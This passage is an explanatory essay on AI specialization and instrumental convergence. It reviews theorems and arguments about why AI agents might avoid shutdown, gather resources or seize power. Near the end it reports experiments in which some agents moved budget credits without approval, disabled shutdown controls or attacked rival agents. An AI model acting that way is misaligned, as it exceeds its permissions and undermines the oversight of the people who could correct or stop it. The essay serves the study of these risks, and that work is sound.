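Here *f*ᵢ is the share of the time that step *i* takes. For two cooks, *s*ᵢ is 2 if both can do the step at once and 1 if they can't. With plenty of space and equipment, *S* is 2. If the cooks share one pot and cooking takes 40% of the time, *S* is 1/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 1.4. A second generalist then adds less, so it may be better for one cook to fetch ingredients while the other serves.

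Mieczkowski and colleagues trained pairs of agents in 3,200 different kitchens without assigning them roles. Pairs specialized less where *S* was higher, with a correlation of −0.49. In a second experiment with kitchens of equal size, the correlation was −0.67, and *S* correctly predicted in 91% of test cases whether a pair would specialize.

In larger kitchens, agents often specialized even where two generalists should have been faster. A narrow role may be easier to learn, so the fact that agents specialize doesn't prove that they benefit from it.

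The measure leaves out any loss from switching between steps and assumes that both agents are equally skilled. That assumption is reasonable for copies of one language model, which also have less reason than people to keep the same role. Adam Smith's pin-makers improved with practice, but developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it, so repeating a task doesn't change the model.

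### Specialists, services or one general model?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that AI researchers should stop aiming for generality. They point out that even people are specialized. The best human chess player is poor at chess compared with a computer, and people don't notice most of the tasks they are bad at.

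Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would do well at every possible task. In his view, brains are general because they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so in practice people can learn only a tiny share of possible tasks.

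Advocates of specialized systems also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no learning method is best for every problem. This is a weak argument against today's general models, because the theorem covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern, whereas problems in medicine, law and programming share language and reasoning.

Goldfeder and colleagues' stronger argument is negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a model worse at another because the two compete for the same weights. Many large models reduce this by sending each input through only some of their parts. Goldfeder and colleagues count this routing as specialization inside the model, which it is, but the developer still trains and sells one general model.

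Another argument for generality is Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this but say that it concerns how to build a system rather than what to build it for. For example, a developer may need to know less and less about proteins and still get the best results by training a model only on proteins.

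Their own goal is a system that can quickly learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and at other useful tasks. That ability is itself very general, so the remaining disagreement is largely about whether one model should keep all its skills at once or learn each when someone needs it.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes a different kind of generality, comprehensive AI services. Many systems would each perform a task, such as translating a text or designing a chip, and some would develop new services. Together they could do everything people expect of artificial general intelligence, without a single agent pursuing its own goals across all the tasks. In a talk published by EA Global (2018), Drexler said agents would be products of this technology rather than its centre.

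In *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, Alexander (2019) thought specialized AI services might be safer and easier to control than a general agent, but warned that people could still misuse them.

AI products today partly fit Drexler's description. Companies sell separate services for programming, research and medicine, and *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) argues that further progress on long tasks increasingly depends on the tools and procedures around a model. But many of these services use the same few general models. Unlike AlphaFold, a medical assistant built on a general model may be able to write a fraudulent email, so keeping it to medicine depends on its training, its instructions and the tools it can use.

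## Do most goals give an agent reason to keep its options open?

Developers can give a general AI model many different goals, and training may produce others that nobody intended. Some researchers think part of the model's behaviour would still be predictable, because certain means are useful for almost any goal.

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, protect their goals from change, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro warned that even a system with a harmless goal could therefore do harm unless people designed it carefully. The drives to acquire resources and to use them can conflict, because using resources usually means committing them.

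*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because these would help in a wide range of situations and for a wide range of final goals (what an agent wants for its own sake). Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, we can't infer an AI's final goal from its intelligence, but we may be able to infer that it would try to survive, because it could do little to achieve its goal otherwise.

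Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People with very different aims file tax returns, for example, but only to avoid trouble.

Bostrom allows exceptions, one of which resembles the contracts that protect specialized suppliers. An agent might change its final goals so that it cares about keeping promises, and let others verify the change, because they would otherwise refuse to deal with it.

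### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, the world is always in one of a finite number of states, and the agent's actions influence which state comes next. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, but each period of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ.

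The power of a state *s* is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

Power(*s*, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get, starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*, the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already in *s* and can't affect that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average per period.

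In the paper's main example, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right. Shutdown is permanent. The room on the right has two states, and the agent can stay in either. The room on the left also has two, but the agent can stay in only one and has to leave the other after each visit.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent that has shut down gets one fixed reward forever, which averages 0.5. An agent in the right-hand room can choose the better of two states, and the higher of two such numbers averages 0.67. An agent in the left-hand room can spend at most half its time in the second state, so its power is about 0.58 if it hardly discounts the future.

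### Counting permutations

These figures depend on how likely each reward function is. To avoid this dependence, Turner and colleagues consider every permutation of a reward function, meaning every way of rearranging its rewards among the states.

Suppose an agent cares only about the long run and can end up permanently either shut down or in one of two states in a room. The three outcomes have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and one of the room's states has it in the other four. Entering the room is therefore optimal for most orders.

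The general proof pairs each reward function that makes shutdown best with one that makes entering the room best, by swapping the rewards of shutdown and a state in the room. Functions that favour shutdown therefore can't outnumber those that favour the room. The same argument applies to any two actions if the options that follow one include a copy of the options that follow the other, with the states relabelled. Having more options isn't enough without such a match, which irregular randomness in the environment can prevent.

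The condition is easier to meet for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, because only the states where they could end up matter. If one of 1,000 permanent states is shutdown and no two rewards are equal, shutdown is best for one in 1,000 permutations of the rewards. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost can reach only one final screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Survival is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

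Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents who care enough about the future would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it. Their theorems cover only agents that act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 paper by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the idea to other ways of making decisions. It gives the example of a rule that picks A if a setting from 1 to 6 is 1, and B otherwise. The rule doesn't optimize anything, but it picks B for most settings. The result doesn't apply to a rule that picks A whatever the setting.

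### What the agent does with its options

An agent that enters the right-hand room goes to whichever of the two states has the higher reward and stays there. No reward function makes it strictly better to keep moving between them. The theorem predicts that most agents will enter the region with more options, but not that they will keep those options open once they are there.

In some situations, most agents should not go where they would have the most power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one state has a power of 3/4 and another 2/3, but going to the more powerful one is optimal only a third of the time. A simple layout produces these numbers. Suppose an agent can go straight to a workshop, where it can settle on job A or job B for good, or to a lobby, where it can stay for good or continue to the workshop. The lobby has more power because it leaves three possible endings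 instead of two. But an agent that prefers one of the jobs should go straight to the workshop, since stopping in the lobby would only delay it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's 2022 thesis, repeats the result and calls it wrong to think that optimal behaviour seeks power by definition.

### Take or wait?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the value of having something from the value of pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few of them try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, since that would delay fetching the milk.

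Gallow then asks what an agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. In a single decision between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. A bias appears when some choices lead to further choices.

In Gallow's "Take or Wait?" game, an agent is offered a different prize each day. It can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and the agent knows what they are, it has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day, because the first prize is its favourite only one time in ten. This holds whether it settles on a complete plan at the start or decides each day while anticipating its later choices.

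The agent waits only until its favourite prize comes up. Half of such agents will have taken a prize by the end of the fifth day, and all of them by the end of the tenth. If the value of each prize is a random number from 0 to 1, the agent's power is 0.91 before the game and 0.5 after it takes a prize. Yet an agent that most wanted the fourth prize loses nothing by taking it. Its power falls because the formal measure also includes goals that favour other prizes.

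Gallow finds a second bias, towards choices that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can take prize A, take prize B, or toss a coin to get either C or D. If the value it places on each prize is drawn independently from the same bell curve, it will choose A about 35% of the time, B about 35%, and the coin toss about 30%. The coin toss is worth the average of two prizes, so it is less likely than a single prize to be the best option or the worst.

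The biases Gallow lists can conflict. Waiting may give an agent more choices but make it less certain what it will eventually get. Taking an irreversible step with a known result makes the outcome more certain but leaves the agent fewer choices.

A bias towards later choices isn't necessarily cautious, either. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. All else being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to more choices.

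Gallow also finds that agents will often be biased towards preserving their desires, as Bostrom expected, but finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or enhancing their own abilities.

### Why power can't always be ranked

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis but finds a limit to what it can predict. The paper describes an agent's position by the gambles it can choose, where each gamble assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utilities are assigned at random. No outcome is favoured in advance, any pattern of preferences is possible, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

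Tarsney defines four ways in which one position can give more power than another.

| Relation | What the more powerful position offers | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every gamble the other offers, and more | More likely than the other |
| Interiority | Every gamble the other offers, with room to shift some probability towards any outcome | Practically certain |
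| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely as the other |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | More likely than the other |

Survival is an example of inclusion if an agent that stays alive can always do nothing and get the same result as if it had died. Free information is another example, since the agent can ignore it. Extra money or computing power may be an example of interiority if it improves the agent's chances of achieving its goal, whatever that goal is. In that case, the agent will accept at least a small risk to get it.

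Relabelling lets Tarsney compare positions that offer different outcomes, but most real choices still involve giving up some possibilities to gain others, and the four relations can't rank many of these choices. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking would work either. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In the other, it can give any one outcome a probability of 25%, and the other nine are then equally likely.

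An agent that is easy to please, liking nine of the outcomes and disliking one, prefers the first position because it is certain to avoid the bad outcome there. In the second, it avoids that outcome only 92% of the time. An agent that is hard to please and likes only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 25% chance of getting that outcome, compared with 11% in the first. We can't say which position a random agent would choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common. A ranking that always put the same position higher would sometimes predict the wrong choice.

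Absolute power avoids this problem. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have every possible gamble available, so no position could be better for it. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about an AI with a good chance of overwhelming power than about one among many rivals of similar strength.

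Even then, the agent has to consider what it would risk. Suppose it values success at 1 and failure at 0. If it could expect 0.3 without seeking power, it should seek power when its chance of success is above 30%, but if it could expect 0.9, that chance would have to be above 90%. After gaining power, the agent would still have to use it to bring about the outcome it wants.

### Thorstad's objections

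Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the formal results fall well short of showing that AI would disempower humanity. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other things matter to Thorstad too. An argument that AI would cause catastrophe has to show that many AIs would seek enough power to disempower everyone, however much this harmed people.

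One of Thorstad's three objections to Turner and colleagues' argument, called premise shifting, is that their theorems are about avoiding shutdown. The theorems would help explain why an AI already trying to disempower people would resist being turned off, but they don't show that an AI would try to disempower people in the first place. This objection is correct, and Turner and colleagues present the step to accumulating resources as a conjecture. Tarsney's interiority relation partly fills the gap by showing why an agent would want resources that help with every goal. It doesn't show how many resources the agent would want, or that it would take them from people.

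Thorstad questions whether the threat is durable, meaning whether it would survive a simple fix. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, in which the agent might count sheep, for example. The agent can enter Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either the problem is easy to solve, or counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

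The best reply is that most goals people would give an AI concern the world outside Dreamland and would assign every state inside it the same reward. Suppose there are ten permanent states outside Dreamland and 990 inside. If each state has its own random reward, the best one is in Dreamland 99% of the time, but if all the Dreamland states share one random reward, that falls to about 9%. This reply makes it plausible again that an AI would avoid shutdown, but it relies on knowing something about the AI's goals, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge.

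Thorstad's remaining objection, the motivational inertness of involution, is about permutations that swap pairs of rewards. An agent acts on its own values, so what it would do if they were rearranged may be irrelevant. A person who wants to help an old lady cross the street could not easily have wanted to rob her instead, no matter how many harmful alternatives there are. Thorstad thinks a capable AI with reasonably good training could likewise learn to prefer shutdown to harming people.

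Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations are more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, but they reply that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent AI would be a serious concern. These replies give reason for caution, but turning a count of permutations into a probability would require evidence about which goals training produces. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has since argued that reward is not what trained systems optimize, which further weakens the link between the theorems and real AI.

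Thorstad also cites a hypothetical case in which GPT-4o refused to infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster. The refusal shows that the model could recognize why the plan was wrong, but it is weak evidence of how a much more capable agent would act.

### Whose uncertainty matters?

The theorems average over goals because the observer doesn't know which one the agent has, though the agent itself may know. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent always acts on a particular reward function, and Tarsney and Gallow likewise assume that it knows what it wants. An option that serves only other goals may increase the agent's power in the formal sense, but it has no value to the agent.

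Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish goal-agnostic power, which is being well placed to achieve many different goals, from goal-robust power, which is being well placed to achieve one fixed goal in changing circumstances. Goal-agnostic power depends on what the observer knows about the agent's goals, and goal-robust power depends on what might go wrong with the agent's plans.

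Suppose, for example, that two people are taking a bus to the airport, and only one has money for a taxi. The bus breaks down 10% of the time, a taxi costs $60, and missing the flight would cost $500. Taking a taxi when the bus breaks down saves $440, so having the money is worth $44 on average. If the bus were certain to arrive, the money wouldn't improve that traveller's chance of catching the flight, but a stranger who didn't know where the traveller was going would still consider it useful.

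Levinstein and Rushing expect capable agents with distant goals to seek robustness, but the form of that robustness depends on the goal. Money is useful for many careers, but not especially for becoming a Catholic monk. A mathematician who wants to prove theorems would cross the street for $10 million but might not spend years earning it.

Control over resources people need is a third kind of power, and the one that threatens them most directly. Robust plans may or may not require it. Levinstein and Rushing personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence, but this figure is not a result of their analysis.

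They illustrate the uncertainty with an AI that wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible. It could seize chip factories, but it might do better to protect the economy that builds the factories and improves the chips. Or it might fill the galaxy with hardy microbes engineered to calculate π. These would make its plan more robust because they could survive disasters that would destroy a computer, but they would be highly specialized and very hard to recall.

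## When would an AI with a goal commit its resources rather than hedge?

An AI whose goal is to find more digits of π could protect the economy, which keeps many plans open, or release microbes that can only calculate. The better choice depends on how sure it is of its goal and methods, how long it can wait, and whether a rival could act first.

### How sure is the agent?

Suppose an AI must put all its resources into method A or method B. The right method yields 10 and the wrong one yields nothing, and tomorrow the AI will learn which is right. If it thinks A is right with probability *p*, committing to A today is worth 10*p*, while waiting is worth 10 times its discount factor for one day. It should commit today only if its confidence is higher than its discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, it has to be more than 90% sure.

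If the news is less reliable, the AI needs less confidence. Suppose tomorrow's test will pick the right method only 80% of the time. Waiting is then worth 10 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 7.2, so the AI should commit today if it is more than 72% sure. If it expects to learn nothing, it should back the likelier method at once, even at 51%. (An AI that reinvests its gains and wants them to grow steadily would divide its resources instead, as Kelly's gamblers do.)

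An agent can also be unsure of its goal. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that a civilization sending colonies to distant galaxies might hedge between theories of what is valuable, because it could not renegotiate the plan once the colonies had left. Similarly, an AI that is unsure what its developers want has a reason to put off irreversible steps until it can ask them.

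Gallow points out that an agent that keeps more options open has to spend more effort deciding. Sotala, in *Simplifying the environment*, suggests that many agents would therefore try to make their surroundings more predictable. People do this when they construct buildings with a steady indoor climate, or keep their drinking glasses in the same cupboard so they never have to search for them.

In simpler surroundings, a specialized method may be good enough. A robot that can grip parts in only one position works well if the conveyor always delivers them that way. In the two-machine workshop example, the general machine earns 6 on either task and the specialized one earns 10 on task A. If both tasks are equally likely, the workshop should be willing to pay up to 4 to make sure its customers want task A.

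Sotala mentions an exception. Losing Go players sometimes complicate the game to confuse their opponents, and an AI that handled complexity better than its rivals might do the same. Destroying existing systems could also make the world harder to predict, because people have studied the world as it is now.

### How long can it wait?

In Gallow's "Take or Wait?" game, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Suppose there are five prizes, one a day, each with a random value between 0 and 1, and the agent knows all five values from the start. If there is no penalty for waiting, the agent takes the first prize only when it is the best of the five, which happens 20% of the time.

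With a discount factor of γ per day, the agent takes the first prize if it is worth more than each of the following: γ times the second, γ² times the third, γ³ times the fourth and γ⁴ times the fifth. For example, if γ is 0.9, a prize worth 0.7 today is better than a prize worth 1 on the fifth day, because 0.9⁴ is about 0.66.

| Discount factor per day | Chance of taking the first prize |
|---|---|
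| 1 (free waiting) | 20% |
| 0.9 | 37% |
| 0.81 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 73% |

Discounting also makes the number of options matter less. Without discounting, increasing the number of prizes from five to ten lowers the chance of taking the first one from 20% to 10%. With a discount factor of 0.9, the chance falls only from 37% to 36%, because the five extra prizes come so late that they are rarely worth waiting for. The theorems about power predict that most agents will go where they have more options, but that prediction is weaker for an impatient agent if the extra options are far in the future.

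Uncertainty about the prizes doesn't necessarily make the agent wait longer. If it sees each prize only on the day of the offer and waiting carries no penalty, it should take the first prize when that prize is worth more than about 0.74, which happens 26% of the time. It would learn more about the other prizes by waiting, but it would lose the first one. The widget firm could wait for news more safely because it could still build the same factory a year later.

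In an essay on what would make an AI seek power, Carlsmith notes that an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. He thinks many of the tasks people want AI to do are too short to give it much reason to gather resources on a large scale. Longer tasks, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio, may give it more reason to. An AI could also end up with a longer time horizon than its developers intended, for example if it took "harmless" to include preventing harm in the distant future.

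### What if a rival could act first?

Suppose an agent does not discount future prizes, but each day there is a 10% chance that a rival will take all the remaining ones. A prize two days away is then worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, of its full value on average. This risk has the same effect as a daily discount factor of 0.9, so the agent takes the first prize 37% of the time. If the agent also discounts future prizes by a factor of 0.9 per day, its combined daily factor is 0.81 and it takes the first prize 48% of the time.

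This assumes that the rival can't take a prize the agent already has. If the rival could, and only what the agent held at the end of the fifth day counted, taking a prize early wouldn't protect it. The agent would again take the first prize only 20% of the time. So a rival gives an agent reason to commit early only if commitment makes its resources safer or keeps the rival out, as building first sometimes does for firms.

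Rivals also affect whether an AI should try to seize power at all, because they lower its chance of success. Carlsmith points out that the AI may also dislike the steps needed to get power, and that a failed attempt may leave it worse off than not trying. But if an AI could easily take over in many ways, it would hardly need to worry about failure and could probably find a method it didn't mind. Even a small benefit from more power might then be enough to make trying worthwhile.

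### Gathering first and converting later

An agent with a distant goal can gather general resources first and convert them into specialized means later. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out the best time for colonists spreading from star to star to make this switch. A colony can use its output to grow or to launch "seeds", ships that found new colonies. It uses the best local resources first, so its growth slows over time.

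Hanson found that the colony should put all its resources into growth until its growth rate falls to the rate at which delay reduces a seed's value, and then put them all into seeds. If it launched some seeds earlier, it would lose more in growth than it gained from their earlier arrival.

The same rule can apply to an AI. Suppose its resources start at 100 and grow by 50% in the first year, 30% in the second, 20% in the third, 10% in the fourth and 5% in the fifth. The table shows what the resources are worth to the AI today if it converts them all after a given number of years.

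| Years of gathering | Resources | Value at a discount factor of 0.95 | Value at 0.9 | Value at 0.8 | Value at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | **100** |
| 1 | 150 | 143 | 135 | 120 | 75 |
| 2 | 195 | 176 | 158 | **125** | 49 |
| 3 | 234 | 201 | **171** | 120 | 29 |
| 4 | 257 | **210** | 169 | 105 | 16 |
| 5 | 270 | 209 | 160 | 89 | 8 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the AI gains from waiting only if its resources grow by at least 11% a year, so it converts them after the third year. If it also faced a 10% chance each year that a rival would take everything it had not yet converted, it would convert after the second year. If its discount factor were 0.5, it would never gather resources.

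Hanson's colony switches all at once because its tenth seed is worth as much as its first. If each further investment in a goal achieved less than the last, an AI would commit resources to the most valuable uses first and convert the rest of its resources gradually. It might also keep a reserve for accidents. Hanson notes that ignoring risk is reasonable when a colony launches many seeds that face separate dangers, but not when one disaster could destroy them all.

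An agent that is gathering resources still has to commit some of them, because growth requires mines, power plants and factories. Arbital's list of useful strategies suggests that an agent would build a dedicated factory for repetitive work, but a general one if several products shared manufacturing steps or none could justify the cost of its own plant. Suppose a general factory costs 100 and makes either of two products for 6 per unit, while a dedicated factory costs 80 and makes only one of them, for 5 per unit. Two dedicated factories are cheaper overall only if the agent needs more than 30 units of each product.

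Arbital also suggests that the agent would make a factory durable once the most efficient design had stopped changing. Before then, a better design might soon make a long-lasting factory obsolete.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues describe an extreme form of gathering resources first and converting them later. They suggest that we see no aliens because advanced civilizations have collected their resources and are now aestivating, which means sleeping through a hot season. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature, so as the universe cools, a civilization could eventually do about 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same energy as it could today.

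The wait would end after about 1.4 trillion years, when the background temperature reached its minimum. Sandberg and colleagues think an advanced civilization would be patient enough to wait that long, partly because it could pause its minds and experience the wait as an instant.

But a civilization can still lose its resources to theft while it pauses. A 10³⁰-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years is growth of about 5 billionths of 1% a year, so by Hanson's rule the civilization should wait only if discounting and the risk of loss together reduce the value of its saved resources by less than that each year. The hypothesis therefore assumes that civilizations can coordinate internally and defend what they hold.

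Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that waiting now brings no such gain. A computer has to get rid of the disorder it creates when it erases errors. Sandberg and colleagues assumed that this disorder must go into the cosmic background, which takes less energy when the background is colder. Bennett and colleagues reply that the universe is full of matter that can absorb it, such as objects at different temperatures. A computer can use each bit of order remaining in that matter to erase one bit of error, and waiting for a colder universe doesn't improve that rate.

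On this account, a civilization has no reason to start waiting before it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up the order in it. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the cosmic background is crude, but their main objection doesn't depend on it. The objection seems to remove the reason for aestivating today. It doesn't remove the reason for gathering matter, since in their model the cooling universe is an extra incentive to take control of matter, even if it is otherwise useless.

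### Racing to the next star

Hanson's colonists can't rely on the coordination and defence that aestivation requires. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty star system, so whoever arrives first gets it. Colonists may want many different things, but after enough generations the ones at the frontier are those who spread fastest.

These colonists use enormous amounts of resources in the race. At the frontier, only one seed from each colony survives on average to found another, so a colony that launches 1,000 seeds loses about 999. Better-protected seeds are also extremely valuable. If a plain seed has a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving the trip, and the danger is constant along the way, a seed that is twice as hard to destroy has a one-in-a-million chance. A colony should be willing to use up to a million times as many resources to make the tougher seed.

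Even so, Hanson finds that if the danger to their seeds is constant along the route, frontier colonists should grow first and launch only after local growth begins to slow. Competition makes them convert nearly everything into ships, but only after this growth. Farther behind the frontier, each generation stays longer before launching. The colonists also leave resources unused if these can't support fast enough growth.

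As Hanson (2008) argues, whether colonists race depends on how well they coordinate. The length of each trip may matter too. *Space races* points out that Hanson's model has short trips and many generations, which gives selection time to favour the fastest colonists. Settlers who travelled long distances in a single trip would go through few generations and could use limited resources.

All these models concern civilizations nobody has observed, so they can only show what follows from their assumptions. The waiting civilization and the racing colonists both begin by gathering resources. What they do next depends largely on whether others can take what they leave unused.

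### Do today's AI agents gather more than they need?

Experiments with current AI agents can test a more modest question, whether the agents take resources or preserve their options without permission. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven office tasks on a computer. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent had to keep a cloud service running on a tight budget and could move credits from another team without approval. In others, it could use an account with a higher computing quota or disable the controls that would shut down its machine.

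Each task had eight versions, which differed in, for example, whether the rules forbade the shortcut, whether anyone was watching and whether the official route worked. The agents took the shortcut or showed similar behaviour in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. When the official route was blocked, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the standard version (33 more cases in 210 runs). Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

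This pattern looks more like agents finding a way to finish a task than building up power for later. But the tasks were short, so even an agent that would gather resources for a distant goal had little reason to do so.

Scarcity can make AI agents more aggressive. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), pairs of agents shared a simulated world with too little energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the instructions described the situation as a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials either way, while four other models, including Claude Sonnet 4, never did. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about six trials per model and set of instructions. The agents were also short of the energy they needed to survive, so the attacks don't show that they would hoard it.

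*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) offers little evidence on whether AI gathers resources for their own sake. It reports that in 18 runs without a task, no agent tried to keep itself going after its session ended, but safety limits allowed the agents only to observe and communicate, so they could not have gathered much even if they had tried.

Training may change how readily a model favours such strategies. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think saved at different stages of training. They gave each version the same 76 prompts on subjects such as avoiding shutdown, hacking and copying itself, and another AI model judged the answers.

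| Stage of training | Share of answers that favoured such strategies |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The rate at which the model favoured power rose and then fell well below where it started, although one might expect training towards a goal to keep raising it. A larger version also ended lower, at 22.4% compared with 35.5% after the first stage.

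The peak is less certain than the final drop, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at step 200, compared with 88% of the final answers. The test measures only what a model writes about these strategies, and the model might act differently when it has real tools.

Together, these experiments provide little evidence that current agents gather resources they don't need. They are much weaker evidence about a capable agent with years to pursue its goal, the kind described in the table of gathering and converting.

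### Is a committed agent safer?

An agent that turns general power into specialized tools gives up some other uses of that power. An AI that spends money on a telescope, for example, can't use that money to bribe an official. An AI with a small goal, such as fetching a quart of milk, may commit very few resources and then stop.

But specialization limits what an agent can do next, which is separate from how much it has already consumed. Suppose a region produces 100 units of electricity a year and people need 60. If an AI stores 50 units in batteries, people are 10 short, but they might get the energy back. If the AI uses those 50 units to calculate π, the shortage is the same and nobody can recover the energy. If it builds a specialized plant that needs 50 units every year, the shortage will last as long as the plant runs.

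In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide a model world into regions and let an agent decide how to use its resources across them. According to MIRI, the research institute where both worked, the model predicts that a powerful agent will reshape the regions where people live unless its goal gives some value to what is there. As in Yudkowsky's argument about trade, the agent will trade with people only while it gains more that way than by taking what they have. Tarsney cautions that the model relies on specific rules for how regions change and how resources produce more resources, so it only weakly supports general claims about AI.

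One agent can have power without reducing another's. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any toppings another suggested. Any one of them could get any pizza, so they all have complete power over the order at the same time. But when one agent uses up land or energy, the others can no longer use it.

An agent may also gather a lot of resources before it commits. In the example of growing resources, the AI with a discount factor of 0.9 holds 234 units when it converts them, while the one with a factor of 0.5 converts its original 100. Impatience therefore limits how much an agent takes, but an impatient agent also cares less about later damage. And an agent that simplifies its surroundings so that a specialized method will work may remove people, because they are unpredictable.

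It matters more whether people can stop the agent and recover what it has taken. The owner of a single-model chip can unplug it and use the electricity for something else, but nobody could stop microbes that had spread through the galaxy or recover the resources they had taken.
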